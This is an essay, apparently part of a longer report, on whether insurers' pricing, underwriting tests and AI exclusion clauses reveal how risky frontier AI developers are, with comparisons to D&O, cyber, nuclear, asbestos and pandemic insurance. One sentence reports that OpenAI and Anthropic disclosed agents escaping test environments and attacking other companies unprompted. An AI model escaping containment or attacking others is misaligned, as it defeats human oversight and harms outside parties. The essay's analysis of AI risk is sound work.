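For a new type of reactor, the pool's engineers have no operating record to score. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (WTW, 2026) is an interview by the broker's head of nuclear insurance with the pool's director of specialty risk engineering about how insurers examine such projects. WTW says this work "quietly determines whether projects move forward", but it advises the projects and has an interest in saying so. Assessing a new reactor is the nearest nuclear parallel to judging a frontier AI developer, although reactor engineers can draw on decades of experience with older designs and on agreed technical standards.

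### Directors' and officers' insurance

Insurers of company directors have to judge people as well as equipment. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders, employees or others sue the people who run a company. Shareholders tend to sue after the share price falls sharply, so an insurer wants to know whether the managers are likely to mislead investors or take undisclosed risks.

Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 underwriters, actuaries, brokers, lawyers and corporate risk managers for *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007). The underwriters said they tried to charge each company according to its own risk and paid close attention to how it was governed. They read the company's application and public accounts and met its senior managers. They asked about "culture", meaning how strictly the company controls itself and passes information around, and "character", meaning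 its leaders' attitude toward risk. These are the qualities an outsider would most like to know about an AI developer. But interviews show what underwriters try to do, not how well they do it, and people who sell a service tend to describe it favorably.

Researchers have used Canadian data to test whether prices reflect these judgments, because Canadian companies usually disclose both the premium and the limit of their directors' insurance, while most American companies disclose neither. *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) found that premiums at Canadian companies were related to measures of how well the companies were governed. This supports the underwriters' account, but Core's measures came from public information, so the insurers may have known nothing that investors didn't.

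*Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering* (Boyer, 2012) comes closer to testing that. It started with 272 Canadian companies that went public between 1995 and 2005, of which 180 had enough information to study. Of these, 126 had bought directors' insurance and 103 had reported both the premium and the limit. The insured companies paid on average about 149,000 Canadian dollars for 24 million dollars of cover, or roughly 0.6 percent of the limit. The highest price per dollar of cover was nearly 40 times the lowest.

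Investors usually could not see these prices when the shares went on sale, because companies first reported them after the end of their first financial year. Boyer found that companies that paid more per dollar of cover had lower returns and more volatile shares in their first year on the market. This held after he allowed for the company's size, debt, industry and board, for possible differences between insured and uninsured companies, and for the way risk and return affect each other. Removing about 15 companies that had revealed their insurance price before the sale made little difference. Hardly any of the public facts about the companies were reliably related to first-year returns.

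The price of cover had no link with returns in the second year, which Boyer explains by saying that investors had by then learned what the insurers knew. Boyer and Stern (2014) also found that insurers charged more per dollar of cover to companies whose shares later did badly in the first year. Their paper, *D&O insurance and IPO performance*, seems to be the published version of the same research.

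This is the best evidence that insurers can rank companies on private information, and it is somewhat relevant to industries without a claims record. Canadian shareholders rarely brought class actions before 2005, so insurers had few local claims to learn from, although they had long experience with such lawsuits in the United States.

The result has several limits. A bad year for a company's shares is not the same as misconduct, and a mining company with honest managers can have very volatile shares. The price per dollar of cover also tends to fall as a company buys more, so part of the 40-fold range reflects policy size. Boyer took the premiums from documents published after the first financial year. If some policies were renewed before then, their insurers could have seen part of the year's share performance before setting the price.

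Other Canadian research points the other way, with high prices coming before good returns. *Three Insights From the Canadian D & O Insurance Market*, an earlier paper by Boyer, found that it was profitable to buy shares in companies with high insurance prices and sell shares in those with low ones. Boyer's data covered only a short period, and the findings may differ because of the kind of company studied, since investors have much less information about newly listed companies. Still, a signal whose direction changes with the sample would be hard to use.

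*Does Mandatory Disclosure of Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance Curb Managerial Opportunism?* (Boubakri and Ghalleb, 2008) studied listed Canadian companies that were selling additional shares, and tested whether insurers charged more when managers had reason to think the shares were overpriced. In the main tests, insurers did not charge more, and well-governed companies did not pay less. A model in which the price and the amount of cover influence each other did show the expected link between higher premiums and worse later performance. The result depends on the statistical method, which suggests that the link is weak.

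They found a clearer pattern in the amount of insurance companies bought. The more cover a company held, the worse its shares did afterward. *Managerial Opportunism?* (Chalmers, Dann and Harford, 2002) had found the same in 72 American companies that went public between 1992 and 1996, measuring share performance over the next three years. According to Boubakri and Ghalleb, that study also found no sign that insurers charged more to companies whose managers had private reasons for pessimism.

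The customer chooses how much cover to seek and knows more about its own risk than the underwriter does, so an outsider might learn more from a developer's sudden request for much larger limits than from the price it pays. But a cautious developer might make the same request, and if no insurer will sell a developer more cover, the amount it holds would not show that it wanted more.

### Questionnaires and the price of cyber insurance

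The strongest case against using premiums to rank companies comes from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the example of cyber insurance to argue that liability insurers will do little to make AI safer. Most of their argument is about why insurers cannot tell good customers from bad ones.

An insurer that wants to rank companies needs a record of who suffered which incidents. American companies have long had to report breaches of personal data, but they did not generally have to report ransomware, espionage or attacks that knock a service offline. They kept many of these quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Early cyber policies covered mostly data breaches because those were the losses insurers could count. Insurers later built up claims data, but attackers changed their methods. An unexpected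 wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

AI incidents are also likely to go unreported. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide, and expect insurers to model them fairly well. They expect much more trouble when an attacker uses AI to find a weakness in software and write an attack that exploits it, because neither the victim nor the insurer may ever learn that AI was involved.

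Without a good record of losses, an insurer could still judge customers by their precautions. Cyber insurers usually do this with long questionnaires, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the answers often leave out how a company has set up its safeguards. For example, a company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code sent to a phone. But if the company requires this for office email and not for an old administrator account, an attacker who finds that account can still get in.

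Because insurers cannot measure precautions well, they set most premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security pays about the same as before. An outsider who sees two companies' premiums learns mainly which one is bigger.

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues came to a somewhat milder conclusion in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), for which they collected more than 100 policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators, along with questionnaires and price schedules. Many insurers used a simple flat rate. Others adjusted it for the customer's revenue or assets, industry, coverage limit and retention. The more sophisticated insurers also used customers' answers about their security, so some premiums did vary with the precautions customers reported. Filed schedules may also understate how far insurers distinguish between large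 customers, because underwriters often price those policies individually.

Insurers could demand more thorough checks, but those that do may lose business. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers push for light assessments and that many insurers keep using questionnaires to avoid annoying their clients. They expect the same pressure in AI insurance, where the checks would be harder and most insurers lack the technical staff to do them.

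The size of the premium explains part of this. At the cyber rates Trout gives, a policy with a $5 million limit brings in between $2,500 and $25,000 a year, which would not pay for a thorough inspection. The average premium for a nuclear site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, and the hypothetical AI policy at the start of this section costs at least $24 million. An insurer that collected that much from one developer could afford to keep engineers there all year, if the developer let them in.

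An insurer that could see every safeguard would still need to know which ones work. Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers lack good evidence on this, partly because of the lawyers that insurers often supply to oversee the investigation after an incident. These lawyers sometimes discourage anyone from recording which safeguards were in place, because an opponent in court could use the record. There is even less agreement about which precautions are good for AI, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will tend to help customers limit legal liability and may require symbolic safeguards that do little to prevent harm.

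Claims data have since given some support to particular controls. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaire answers with their cyber claims and found that several controls were associated with fewer incidents, especially "hardening", which means closing off unnecessary functions and changing unsafe default settings. Multi-factor authentication helped when a company used it across all its remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. This fits Schwarcz and Wolff's point about configuration, but it also means that insurers can get more useful answers by asking more precise questions.

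The broker's result may reflect general competence, because a company that hardens its computers probably does other things well too. Anyone deciding which safeguards to require would have to rule this out, but an insurer ranking companies would not, since it can use a sign of careful management whether or not that sign prevents losses. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is therefore stronger against insurers as private regulators than against premiums as a source of information.

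### What crude prices can still do

Trout's defense of insurance does not require insurers to rank companies precisely. He distinguishes how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it, such as how many miles a driver covers and how cautiously they drive each one. Insurers find care much harder to assess than amount. But a premium that grows with a company's revenue makes a larger operation more expensive, so it can discourage some risky growth even if the insurer knows nothing about the company's precautions.

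This may reduce harm, but it does not help an outsider identify the careless company. A developer with many customers and strict safeguards would pay more than a reckless newcomer with few sales. Revenue is also a poor measure of the activity that worries people most, because a developer can train and test a dangerous model for months before earning anything from it.

Insurers can also refuse to cover a company unless it adopts certain safeguards. The public could then learn something from a developer having cover, if people know what the insurer required and that the insurer checked. Such a condition separates companies that meet a minimum from those that do not, but does not show how companies above the minimum differ. If the insurer relies on the company's own answers, it may discover a false one only after a loss, when it investigates the claim and can refuse to pay.

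Trout and his critics disagree most about what insurers will do when the possible losses are very large. Trout expects them to work harder before an accident, as the nuclear pool does with its inspections, because learning from claims would be too slow and expensive. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to be wary of offering big policies, as cyber insurers have been with attacks that could hit many customers through one software or cloud provider. Both may be right about different markets, because an insurer has more reason to investigate when it can lose more.

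### What AI underwriters examine in 2026

Some AI insurers hope to avoid the weaknesses of cyber questionnaires by testing the systems they cover. The most detailed plan is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which deals with AI agents, systems that receive a general instruction, make a plan and then act with little or no human supervision. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, led the work. More than 30 people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies contributed, though not all of them endorse every claim. Much of what the paper describes is a recommendation to the industry and not yet common practice.

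Trout and colleagues accept that claims records will not be enough. By their figures, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a price based on last year's claims would reflect systems that customers no longer use. They want underwriters to ask what safeguards a system has and how well the company's staff understand and govern it. They also want insurers to run or require performance tests, red teaming (trying to make the system misbehave) and, in some cases, chaos testing (deliberately breaking parts of its environment to see how it responds).

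The scores would then substitute for claims data. Suppose an insurer tests a customer-service agent on 10,000 simulated requests and the agent wrongly grants a refund in 12 of them, at an average cost of $500. If the company handles a million requests a year, the insurer can expect about 1,200 mistakes costing $600,000. A rival with the same number of requests whose agent made 36 mistakes in the test would have an expected cost of $1.8 million. The insurer can rank the two companies without relying on their own descriptions of their precautions, which cyber insurers have found very hard to do.

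The method fails for very rare events. If an agent completes the same 10,000 requests without one kind of failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate of that failure is below about 3 in 10,000. For a company with a million requests a year, that still allows for up to about 300 failures. A test of this size would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100 million requests and kills thousands of people.

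Most insurers do not test yet. Trout and colleagues say that the great majority of the risk from agents falls under older policies that do not mention AI, and that insurers have not charged for it. They cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, but they suggest that many underwriters know little about how their customers use AI.

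Two existing products go further. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, against which auditors can certify a company. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society section includes safeguards against people using the agent for cyberattacks or to develop weapons of mass destruction. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI models that perform worse than their makers promised, and its specialists estimate the chance of this from the model's test results. This is a fairly precise way to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, but it deals with ordinary errors.

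The "society" requirements of AIUC-1 concern catastrophic harm, but they apply to a finished product, and the companies that seek certification mostly build or use agents that run on someone else's model. An agent can meet the standard even if the underlying model's developer protects the model poorly against theft or tests it carelessly before release.

Trout and colleagues say that weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems will need purpose-built institutions rather than ordinary underwriting. These might include a mutual for frontier developers and a government backstop, which is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. An insurer that follows this advice has little reason to investigate those companies.

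Underwriters of businesses that use AI could still rank developers indirectly. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should depend on the AI system's specifications, and three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of the deployments they describe. If insurers charged more for agents built on one company's model than for the same agents built on another's, the difference would show which model they thought caused more claims.

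A lower price would not necessarily mean that the developer posed less risk of catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A very capable model may also make fewer mistakes when handling a shop's refunds, so an insurer could reasonably charge the shop less for using it, even though it would be more useful to a criminal.

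## What AI exclusions in business policies show

Few insurers charge different prices for different AI models. Their most common response has been to ask state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Public state filings contained thousands of these requests by the summer of 2026, but they may not reflect how dangerous insurers think AI is.

### The standard forms and Berkley's clause

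Most American insurers base their liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that these forms underlie about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies. In July 2025 ISO published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers companies against ordinary claims by outsiders, such as a customer who slips on a wet floor. Insurers had asked for the clauses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The clauses became available for use in January 2026.

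The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader clause of its own for other kinds of policy.

| Clause | Policies it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy and copyright claims |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers goods already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |
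| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. The exclusion requires only that the loss arise out of such a system. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may refuse to pay.

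Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that, read literally, this includes software companies had used for years before chatbots. The clause also excludes claims over what a company has told investors about AI. CSIS notes that the exclusion applies even to alleged use, so an insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved.

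### Filing a clause and using it

By CSIS's count, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Rosanes reports a newer count of 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to the end of July, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states adds 40 to the total, which leaves out the surplus lines market.

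Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives a much lower approval rate than The Information's figure of more than 80 percent. It reports that Insuraviews, a company that analyzes insurance filings, found an approval rate of just over 41 percent between January 1 and April 21, and a rejection rate below 1 percent. Many filings were presumably still pending, in which case regulators had approved at least 97 percent of the requests they had decided. Regulators who objected complained of vague definitions or overly broad wording. They were checking whether the contract was fair and clear, so a high approval rate is no evidence about the danger of AI.

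An exclusion can be in force in a state without being in anyone's policy. Big "I" describes these forms as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may apply only to some customers, or never. In some states a form counts as approved if the regulator does not object within a set time, which gives insurers a reason to file long before they decide whether to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In October 2026 a spokesman explained AIG's filings by saying that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

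It is unclear how often insurers attach the clauses. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies. Late in 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited. It advised companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, that an insurer could apply to an AI claim. A year earlier, the co-founder of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer that was about to start selling replacement cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the new forms immediately.

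### Reasons to exclude AI

Most business policies do not mention AI, so they cover some AI losses by default, which is known as silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". These insurers may be collecting no premium for a growing source of claims, and they can end that exposure by adding an exclusion at the next renewal. Lam argues that exclusions also keep insurance available, since an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure the customer at all.

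Ending silent cover with an exclusion has a small drawback for insurers. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that older policies without it were broader. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion in 2026 may therefore find it harder to deny an AI claim under its 2023 policy.

Insurers also worry about correlated losses, where many claims arise from one cause. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always pay between $7 million and $13 million in total. If all the businesses instead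 use the same model, and the error comes from a flaw that affects them all at once, the expected payout is still $10 million a year. But the insurer then has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion, so it needs far more capital to sell the same policies.

An insurer could reasonably refuse to sell these policies, although each business faces the same risk in both cases. The losses in the example are only financial. Fear of correlated losses is therefore a poor guide to how severely AI would harm any one victim.

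Some insurers may be excluding AI from business policies so that they can sell cover for it separately. Law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) says insurers are adding exclusions while trying to market separate AI policies, much as they did with pollution and cyber risks. HSB, part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. PYMNTS reports that such separate policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million.

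Plans to sell the excluded coverage separately can't explain every exclusion. Rosanes describes a review that found no licensed insurer offering contractors a separate policy to replace that coverage. Where no replacement exists, the insurer is more likely avoiding a loss it cannot estimate than preparing to charge for covering it.

### How far a filing should change anyone's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that frontier AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and then learns that a large insurer has filed the standard exclusion. If the risk is serious, the probability of that filing might be 95 percent. If AI is merely new, poorly understood and a source of lawsuits, the probability might still be 90 percent, because the insurer would want to end silent cover and avoid correlated losses. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06, so the outsider's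 estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

The two probabilities are guesses, but there is good reason to think they are close. General liability policies belong mostly to deployers, the businesses that use AI made by others. Of the 4,078 records counted, 3,955 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. If a criminal used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the victims might sue the chatbot's developer, but they would have no case against a florist who used the same chatbot to write advertisements. Even an insurer certain that such an attack was coming would have no more reason to exclude AI from the florist's policy.

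The overlap is larger for cyberattacks. An attack that spread through a model or agent used by thousands of businesses could lead to claims against many of them, so an insurer that thought this likely would have a stronger motive to exclude AI. This is a reason to put the ratio slightly above one.

Actual lawsuits suggest that insurers have more ordinary claims in mind. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI-related lawsuits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Patent infringement made up 11.9 percent of the cases, copyright 11.2 percent, and violations of privacy and similar personal rights 10.2 percent. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking at least $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Form CG 40 48 would exclude this sort of claim from coverage,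 and an insurer could want that exclusion without believing that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

Insurers also file exclusions for hazards that nobody regards as catastrophic. The package of forms containing the AI clauses also had new exclusions for assault or battery, human trafficking and punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Insuraviews counted about 15,000 exclusions of all kinds among the 40,000 forms that insurers filed in the first sixteen weeks of 2026. Insurers filed about 40 percent of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after other policies run out, compared with more than half of their human trafficking exclusions. The AI share is therefore weak evidence that insurers have a special fear of very large AI losses.

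Multiplying by 1.06 once for each of 60 filings would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 74, but most of these insurers were deciding whether to adopt the same wording from the same supplier. Seven of them account for over 60 percent of the AI filings that Insuraviews studied, and its analysts concluded that the pattern pointed to ISO's influence and "coordinated form development". The 60 filings together are therefore probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single filing.

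There is also little sign that the insurers had information that outsiders lacked. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in mid-2025 and described their answers as "views and opinions rather than data in most cases".

### Exclusions that would be better evidence

An exclusion is more informative if an insurer would have little reason to write it unless it took the danger seriously. One example would be a clause in a developer's policy that excluded deaths from a weapon designed with AI but still covered other AI losses. If insurers would write such a clause 20 percent of the time when the risk is serious and 5 percent of the time when it is not, the ratio is 4, and a 10 percent estimate that the risk is serious should rise to about 31 percent. These figures are again invented. The ratio would be smaller if lawyers had copied the clause from a checklist of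 alarming possibilities.

Clauses that name particular developers could also signal risk if they treated similar products differently. Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion that names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E, but only as examples of generative AI. The list doesn't rank models by danger, and it is out of date because Google renamed Bard in early 2024. Testudo went further and declined to insure generative AI developers in its first product, while covering the businesses that use their systems. It said developers already have cover under traditional policies for technology companies, a reason that has little to do with danger.

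Reinsurers are better placed to judge correlated losses because they would receive claims from many insurers at once if one model failed. Their contracts with insurers, called treaties, can also contain exclusions. A clause that excluded only losses above a stated sum from a single model would suggest that the reinsurer had estimated how far one failure could spread. A blanket AI exclusion would be much weaker evidence of this. Treaties are private, so outsiders might learn about these clauses only from the insurers bound by them.

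A Verisk spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the company was considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. Agents are closer to the dangers that worry people about frontier AI, but an exclusion for them would have been more informative to outsiders in 2024. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies without instructions to do so. The existing definition also covers systems that create code and responses, so it probably includes many agents already.

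The exceptions to AI exclusions may be the most useful details of the 2027 renewals. Insuraviews' analysts expect insurers to divide into those that exclude AI completely and those that restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Such exceptions would show which precautions insurers think matter, but they would apply to businesses that use AI, so they would be better evidence about careless users than about the companies that train the models.

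### The dispute within the market

Insurers and brokers disagree about whether AI should be excluded at all. In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of insurance brokerage at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said on an earnings call that month that there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

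Studer argued that AI mostly contributes to losses that insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate its part in causing them. If a warehouse robot that uses AI injures a visitor, the insurer and the customer could spend years arguing about whether the injury arose out of the AI or a wet floor. Studer said that other AI risks expose gaps in existing products, which insurers can adapt. He was not certain that any risk was unique to AI, although he accepted in his letter that agents create "genuinely novel exposures".

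Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. Insurers have an interest in narrower cover, and limited claims so far do little to reassure an underwriter worried about 10,000 arriving at once. The courts may settle part of the argument. Judges generally read exclusions narrowly, and Policyholder Pulse expects customers to argue that a clause as wide as Berkley's leaves them with almost no cover once AI is part of all their work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret the new clauses.

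Marsh also said in its letter that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. The 2027 renewals could therefore be better evidence than the filings were, because filing a standard form costs an insurer almost nothing, while attaching it to a policy may now lose the insurer a customer. An insurer that attaches it anyway probably expects its AI claims to exceed the premiums it gives up, though it may expect mostly defamation and copyright claims.

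## How often insurers' warnings have proved right

It may take years to learn whether insurers were right to exclude AI, but many of their older decisions can already be judged. An exclusion or refusal counts as a hit if serious harm followed and as a false alarm if little happened. It counts as a miss if insurers covered a hazard without concern and then had to pay for a disaster.

| Hazard | What insurers did | What they had to go on | What followed |
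|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust, by 1918 | Life insurers generally refused asbestos workers | Experience with other dusty trades | Lung disease and cancer; mass lawsuits from the 1970s |
| Viruses, 2006 | Wrote a standard exclusion for business property policies | SARS claims and fear of avian flu | The COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 |
| Year 2000 computer fault, late 1990s | Wrote standard exclusions | A known fault in the way programs stored dates | Few serious failures, after huge spending on repairs |
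| Electromagnetic fields, from the 1990s | Excluded them from some liability policies | Disputed studies of cancer | No established harm |
| Carbon nanotubes, 2008 | One insurer excluded them | Experiments on mice | No known disease in people so far |
| Terrorism, before September 2001 | Covered it at no extra charge | Earlier bombings | $32.5 billion in insured losses |
| Mortgage securities, before 2008 | AIG guaranteed them for a small fee | Models of borrowers' defaults | A government rescue |
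| Ransomware, before 2019 | Cyber insurers covered it at stable prices | A few years of claims | Losses that doubled or tripled many premiums |

### Asbestos

American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers more than 50 years before the mass lawsuits over asbestos, because of the "assumed" harm of the work. Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported this in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)* (1918), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

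Insurers had very little data on asbestos itself. Between 1907 and 1914 Prudential recorded only 13 deaths among asbestos workers, three of them from tuberculosis. Several standard textbooks on occupational disease did not mention asbestos. In Britain an inspector found that five people with phthisis, an old name for tuberculosis and similar wasting diseases of the lungs, died within five years at an asbestos-weaving factory with fewer than 40 workers. Spatz's *Issues in Asbestos Disease Compensation* also describes scattered reports of lung scarring among asbestos factory workers in the first two decades of the century.

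The evidence on flint dust was much stronger than the evidence on asbestos. Among the flint knappers of Brandon in eastern England, who shaped the stone by hand, about 41 in every 1,000 died of phthisis each year, compared with 1.6 in every 1,000 men in England and Wales. Hoffman wrote that all American life insurers considered flint workers uninsurable. Insurers seem to have reasoned about asbestos by analogy, since it was another mineral dust that workers breathed in all day.

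Life insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers is informative because they did not turn away every dusty trade. Hoffman's bulletin also gives death records for insured stonecutters and metal grinders, so insurers accepted at least some workers from those trades. They were right that asbestos was dangerous but misunderstood why. Hoffman worried that the dust made workers prone to tuberculosis, whereas asbestos kills mainly by scarring the lungs and causing cancer. Researchers did not firmly establish the link with cancer until the 1950s and 1960s.

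Liability insurers meanwhile covered the companies that made and sold asbestos products. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn an insulation worker, and hundreds of thousands of claims followed. By the end of 2002 American defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. Life insurers had signalled the hazard correctly, but liability insurers failed to, at great expense.

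Life insurers paid when a worker died, whatever the cause, while liability insurers paid only if a court held the manufacturer responsible, which must have seemed unlikely for decades. An outsider who looked only at the manufacturers' insurance would probably have seen no sign of danger. Outsiders also hope to learn about frontier AI developers from their liability insurance.

Life insurers' knowledge about asbestos also did not spread far. In April 1957 the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) heard a presentation on the health of asbestos workers. A copy of the proceedings was later a plaintiff's exhibit in a lawsuit. Hoffman's bulletin had been public since 1918, but American use of asbestos kept growing until 1973.

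### The virus exclusion and the 2020 pandemic

The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 infected about 8,000 people, mostly in Asia, and led to millions of dollars in claims for lost business. The hotel chain Mandarin Oriental alone received $16 million. *COVID-19 and Business-Income Insurance* (Miller, Lewis and Kozak, 2022) uses internal documents from a lawsuit to show how the Insurance Services Office (ISO) responded. In 2005 a panel of nine people from insurance companies discussed a draft clause that would exclude coverage for contamination of property, including by viruses such as SARS. ISO later replaced it with a narrower clause that excluded only losses from viruses and bacteria.

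ISO sent that clause to state regulators in July 2006. Its covering circular named SARS, avian flu and anthrax and mentioned "the specter of pandemic", according to *ISO Excluded Coronavirus Coverage 15 Years Ago*, by the law firm White and Williams. The American Association of Insurance Services, which also drafts policy forms, filed its own exclusion that November with a possible avian flu pandemic in mind, Insurance Journal reported in *Association Files to Exclude ‘Virus or Bacteria’ Related Diseases* (2006).

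Insurers and their customers still disagree about what the clause changed. ISO told regulators that property policies had never paid for losses of this kind. Miller and colleagues, who argue the policyholders' side, reply that insurers had paid SARS claims and that an early ISO draft called the change "a reduction in coverage". ISO later dropped that description, saying the pollution exclusion was already meant to apply to contamination. The hotel payment doesn't settle the question, because a large international chain may have bought a policy with different wording.

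COVID-19 arrived 14 years after the clause. In 2020 American regulators surveyed insurers that had sold nearly eight million policies covering lost business income. Of those policies, 83 percent excluded viruses or pandemics and 98 percent required physical loss (National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 2020).

The 2006 virus exclusion is the clearest example in the table of a warning that proved right, but outsiders would have learned little from it. Governments were already preparing publicly for avian flu, and the clause didn't indicate how likely a pandemic was. The head of an American insurance trade group later explained that policies exclude viruses because pandemics interrupt nearly all businesses at once (reported in ProgramBusiness' *Triple-I’s CEO Tells Congress Global Pandemics Are Uninsurable*). An insurer with that concern would exclude viruses whether it expected a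 pandemic every ten years or every two hundred.

Some insurers lost heavily on business interruption anyway. Trout attributes this to unforeseen long lockdowns and unclear policy wording. According to the regulators' figures, about 1.3 million American policies had no virus exclusion, although the standard clause had been available for years. Most American courts that ruled on coverage for COVID-19 losses sided with insurers, largely because they did not consider closing because of a virus a physical loss. In Britain, where many policies had different wording, the Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in January 2021.

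Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well. They model epidemics, and rules such as the European Union's Solvency II require them to hold capital against a jump in deaths. They kept selling cover for pandemics, which property insurers refused to insure, so an insurer can take a hazard seriously and still cover it.

### Warnings that no disaster followed

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. ISO wrote standard exclusions for such failures in the late 1990s, and many insurers added them to their policies. On January 1, 2000, scattered faults occurred, including a brief outage in an American spy satellite system, but there was no disaster.

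Warnings about the year 2000 computer fault may not have been a false alarm. Little went wrong, possibly because companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Skeptics point out that countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right, since much of the repair work may have been unnecessary and some of it essential.

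Exclusions may also have prompted some of the repairs, because a company without insurance for a failure has more reason to prevent it. If the repairs prevent the failure, the insurers' warning can look mistaken. The same could happen with AI if insurers' refusals led developers to take effective precautions.

Outsiders learned very little from the Year 2000 exclusions, because the computer fault was already regularly front-page news by the time insurers wrote them.

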